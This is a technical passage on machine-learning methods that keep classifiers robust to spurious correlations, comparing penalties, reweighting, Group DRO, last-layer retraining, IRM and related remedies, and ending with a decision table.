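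To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, with either a conditional or an unconditional penalty. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to carry a signal correlated with the review score. Switching the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best unconditional one, which also lowered accuracy.

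They then used sentiment as the attribute to ignore. The unconditional penalty made the model *more* sensitive to swapped adjectives when the label caused the text, but it gave the best accuracy under correlation shift when the text caused the label. The penalties that matched the causal direction lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training data.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a classifier can satisfy them and its predictions can still change with s2 in individual cases. Invariance can also be too strict. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful, but an invariant classifier has to ignore the extra length because sentiment caused it. Before choosing a penalty, a user should ask whether the attribute affects the label in a way that will still hold when the classifier is deployed.

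### Equalised odds

Fairness researchers call the conditional requirement equalised odds, which means that a classifier's prediction is independent of a protected attribute given the true label. Smiling men and smiling women must then have the same chance of being classified as smiling, and so must unsmiling men and unsmiling women. Demographic parity instead requires the classifier to label the same share of men and women as smiling, whatever their true expressions.

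At correlation 0.8, where nine in ten men and one in ten women smile, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity has an error of at least 40%, averaged over the two sexes. If it labels a share r of each sex as smiling, its error is at least |0.9 − r| for men and |r − 0.1| for women. Equalised odds does not impose this limit, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds.

Equalised odds also makes accuracy independent of the correlation. Under equalised odds, the error rate is e1 for smiling people and e0 for unsmiling people, regardless of sex. If a share p of people smile, the overall error is p·e1 + (1 − p)·e0. The correlation does not appear in this formula, so a correlation shift cannot change the error.

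The CMI penalty compares z1 with z2, whereas equalised odds compares the prediction of s1 with the label s2. If z2 determines s2 completely, the data-processing inequality connects the two:

I(z1; s2 | s1) ≤ I(z1; z2 | s1).

When the right-hand side is zero, every prediction made from z1 satisfies equalised odds, but this guarantee fails if z2 is noisy. CIRCE, which penalises dependence on the label directly, does not need it.

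On the face data, the CMI penalty brought the classifier closer to equalised odds but did not achieve it. The gap in error rates between unsmiling men and unsmiling women was 45 percentage points under the baseline and 16 under the penalty. These figures are only a rough guide, because they probably include errors in classifying sex.

### Reweighting gives the same linear solution

With both labels available, one can give each example the weight

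w(s1, s2) = q(s1, s2) / p(s1, s2),

where p is the frequency of its combination in training and q is the frequency it would have if the attributes were independent. A correlation shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each combination unchanged, so the weighted average loss on the training data equals the ordinary average loss on uncorrelated data.

In the linear problem with A = I and noise variance v, the weights make the attributes uncorrelated, so Cov(s, x) = I and Cov(x) = (1 + v)I. The best linear prediction is then

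ŝ = Cov(s, x) · Cov(x)⁻¹ · x = x / (1 + v).

This is exactly the CMI solution with its best readouts. The two methods also agree for any A with orthogonal columns.

Reweighting and the CMI constraints differ when the attributes leave overlapping patterns in the readings. In the earlier example, reweighting does not have to hide shared noise as the constraints do, though it mixes the attributes slightly to reduce the noise. At correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8, reweighting explains 90.7%, 90.1% and 89.4% of the variance, compared with 91.4%, 89.7% and 88.0% under the constraints. Reweighting is therefore more robust here, and it is also simpler.

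Its cost is that a few examples carry much of the weight. For two balanced binary attributes with correlation c, common combinations get a weight of 1/(1 + c) and rare ones 1/(1 − c). The usual formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², then gives a share 1 − c² of the original sample. Discarding common examples until all four combinations are equally frequent leaves a share of 1 − c:

| Training correlation | Weight of a common example | Weight of a rare example | Effective sample with weights | Sample left after discarding |
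|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 20 | 10% | 5% |

At correlation 0.8, the 10,260 training faces would be about as informative after weighting as 3,700 unweighted ones, and discarding faces to balance the attributes would leave 2,052. The problem is worse for normally distributed attributes, because the weights have no upper limit and their variance is infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5. The equivalence in the linear problem at 0.8 therefore assumes unlimited data.

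This shortage also affects the CMI penalty. To detect traces of a beard in the subspace for smiling, the discriminator has to compare men and women with the same expression, and for each expression, one sex is rare.

### Why reweighting can fail in large networks

A large network can often fit its whole training set. Once it classifies every unsmiling man in that set correctly and confidently, the loss on those images is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by five changes almost nothing. The network may have memorised the rare faces while still using sex to classify new ones.

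Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this fading effect across several architectures and datasets. When a network could separate the training data, the weights influenced it early in training but less and less as training continued. L2 regularisation, which discourages large parameters, and batch normalisation restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. They point out that L2 regularisation is an awkward remedy because nobody knows how much of it corresponds to the intended weights.

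Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this theoretically using margins, the distances between training examples and the decision boundary. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards a boundary with a large margin, and the weights have little effect on where that boundary lies. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights' effect faded in networks trained on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

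Evidence from pretrained models is less direct. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image model, to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. Giving the rarer class more weight led to very poor accuracy on the worst group, and discarding examples from the larger class worked best. On Waterbirds, however, discarding examples can do substantial harm. These tests balanced the classes rather than the combinations of class and attribute, so they show that the balancing method matters but not which method works best against a correlation shift.

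The CMI penalty stays in the objective after the prediction losses have vanished, so its effect might be less likely to fade. But it too acts only on training images, and a network could also memorise their representations. Comparing the penalty with a weighted baseline on the correlated faces, with and without early stopping, would show more reliably than theory can whether its effect fades less.

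### Other remedies

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In the usual version, each combination of attributes has a weight that grows while its loss is high. An optional correction adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where the user chooses C. For the faces, this correction would be three times as large for unsmiling men as for smiling men. Group DRO needs both labels for all training and validation images. It also needs strong regularisation or early stopping, because a network can memorise the rare images, which leaves no group with a high training loss to improve. In the tabular experiments of Reddy and colleagues, where the groups were environments, Group DRO reached 72.3% on new environments, one point below the same kind of network trained normally.

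Last-layer retraining keeps the encoder of an ordinary classifier and fits only a new final layer, using held-out data. Its best-known form, deep feature reweighting, balances all the groups in the held-out set, so only that set needs both labels. The method assumes that the encoder has already learned the right features and that the final layer merely relies too much on the wrong ones. Hill and colleagues tested why it works on ResNet-50 and BERT, varying the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out sets. Retraining helped much only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy was then close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance as the held-out set. Better balance therefore seems to explain most of the benefit. This supports rebalancing in general, and retraining only the last layer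 is a way to do it with little compute.

Last-layer retraining can repair the predictions while leaving the subspaces mixed, as the linear problem shows. Each of the supervised baseline's subspaces, z1 and z2, holds one number that mixes the two readings, but together the two numbers still determine both readings. A new final layer that takes both numbers as input can therefore recover the robust solution and explain 90.9% of the variance. If each readout may use only its own subspace, refitting can only rescale that subspace's number, and the variance explained on uncorrelated data rises only from 87.6% to 88.2%.

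Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does not need labels for the attribute that the classifier should ignore. It needs training data from several environments in which the correlation differs, and it looks for a representation for which the same readout is best in every environment. Suppose sex and smiling have a correlation of 0.9 at one photo agency and 0.7 at another. By the log-odds formula, the best weight for sex is 2.9 at the first agency and 1.7 at the second, so a representation that includes sex does not meet this requirement. IRM has done poorly in practice. Reddy and colleagues report 64.9% on new environments, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training. They averaged over five random settings, which penalises methods that need careful tuning, but their slides for the 2026 conference version show an even larger gap, with 65.5% for IRM and 80.9% for ordinary training.

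Instead of independence, Roth and colleagues require factorised support, which means that every combination of factor values must be possible. They penalise the Hausdorff distance between the set of value pairs that occur and the set of all pairs that can be formed by recombining those values. This is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

At correlation 0.8, all four combinations of sex and smiling occur, so the correct representation incurs no penalty. If each attribute is coded as +1 or −1, a representation could instead store their sum and difference. Each of these can be −2, 0 or 2, but exactly one of them is always zero, so only four of the nine pairs occur and the mixed representation incurs a penalty. The method needs no attribute labels, and Roth and colleagues report that it has improved disentanglement scores on correlated data by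 more than 60% in some settings.

Factorised support works less well when the data are noisy. Normally distributed variables can take any pair of values, however mixed they are, so in the linear problem factorised support cannot distinguish the supervised baseline from the CMI solution. It also depends on rare combinations appearing in the minibatch. At correlation 0.8, a minibatch of 128 faces contains about six unsmiling men, but at 0.96 only one or two on average.

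### When rare examples are very few

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several remedies under much harsher conditions than most earlier studies. For four of their five image datasets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of each, 98% of images had the usual combination of label and misleading feature, a correlation of 0.96, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. In earlier studies where Group DRO and deep feature reweighting succeeded, the rare groups had several hundred examples.

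Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than both. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Edit each training image just enough to change the classifier's decision.
3. Ask an expert whether the true class has changed too.
4. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with its original label, and train again.

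If adding a beard made a classifier call an unsmiling face smiling, the edited picture would become a new example of an unsmiling man. So the method can work even when a combination is missing from the data, whereas Group DRO and balanced retraining need examples of it. However, Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced the method. Experiments can also use an unbiased model in place of the human expert, which makes step 3 easier than in practice.

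The study also warns more generally that settings are hard to choose when a group has very few validation images. With two images, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a user cannot tell a good learning rate or penalty weight from a bad one. This affects the CMI penalty at least as much as the simpler methods, because it has more settings to choose.

### A decision table

The table assumes that the correlation is likely to change enough to justify a remedy. "Hundreds" is a rough threshold based on the group sizes in earlier successful studies. Results on balanced validation data from the actual application should override these suggestions.

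| Labels available | Direction of causation | Separate subspaces needed? | Images per rare combination | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, on all images | Label causes input | No | Hundreds or more | A balanced subset, or reweighting with early stopping; then Group DRO if one group still lags |
| Both, on a held-out set only | Label causes input | No | Hundreds or more in the held-out set | Last-layer retraining on balanced data |
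| Both, on all images | Label causes input | Yes | Hundreds or more | CMI penalty, or CIRCE for continuous attributes |
| One label on many images, both on few | Label causes input | Yes or no | Hundreds, mostly unidentified | CMI penalty |
| Both, on all images | Input causes label, with a common cause | No | Hundreds or more | An unconditional penalty on dependence between the prediction and the other attribute |
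| Only the label to predict, from several environments | Either | No | Unknown | IRM, with ordinary training as a control |
| None | Attributes cause input | Yes | Enough to appear in most minibatches | Factorised support |
| Any | Either | Yes or no | A handful or none | Collect more images, or create them by editing with expert checks |
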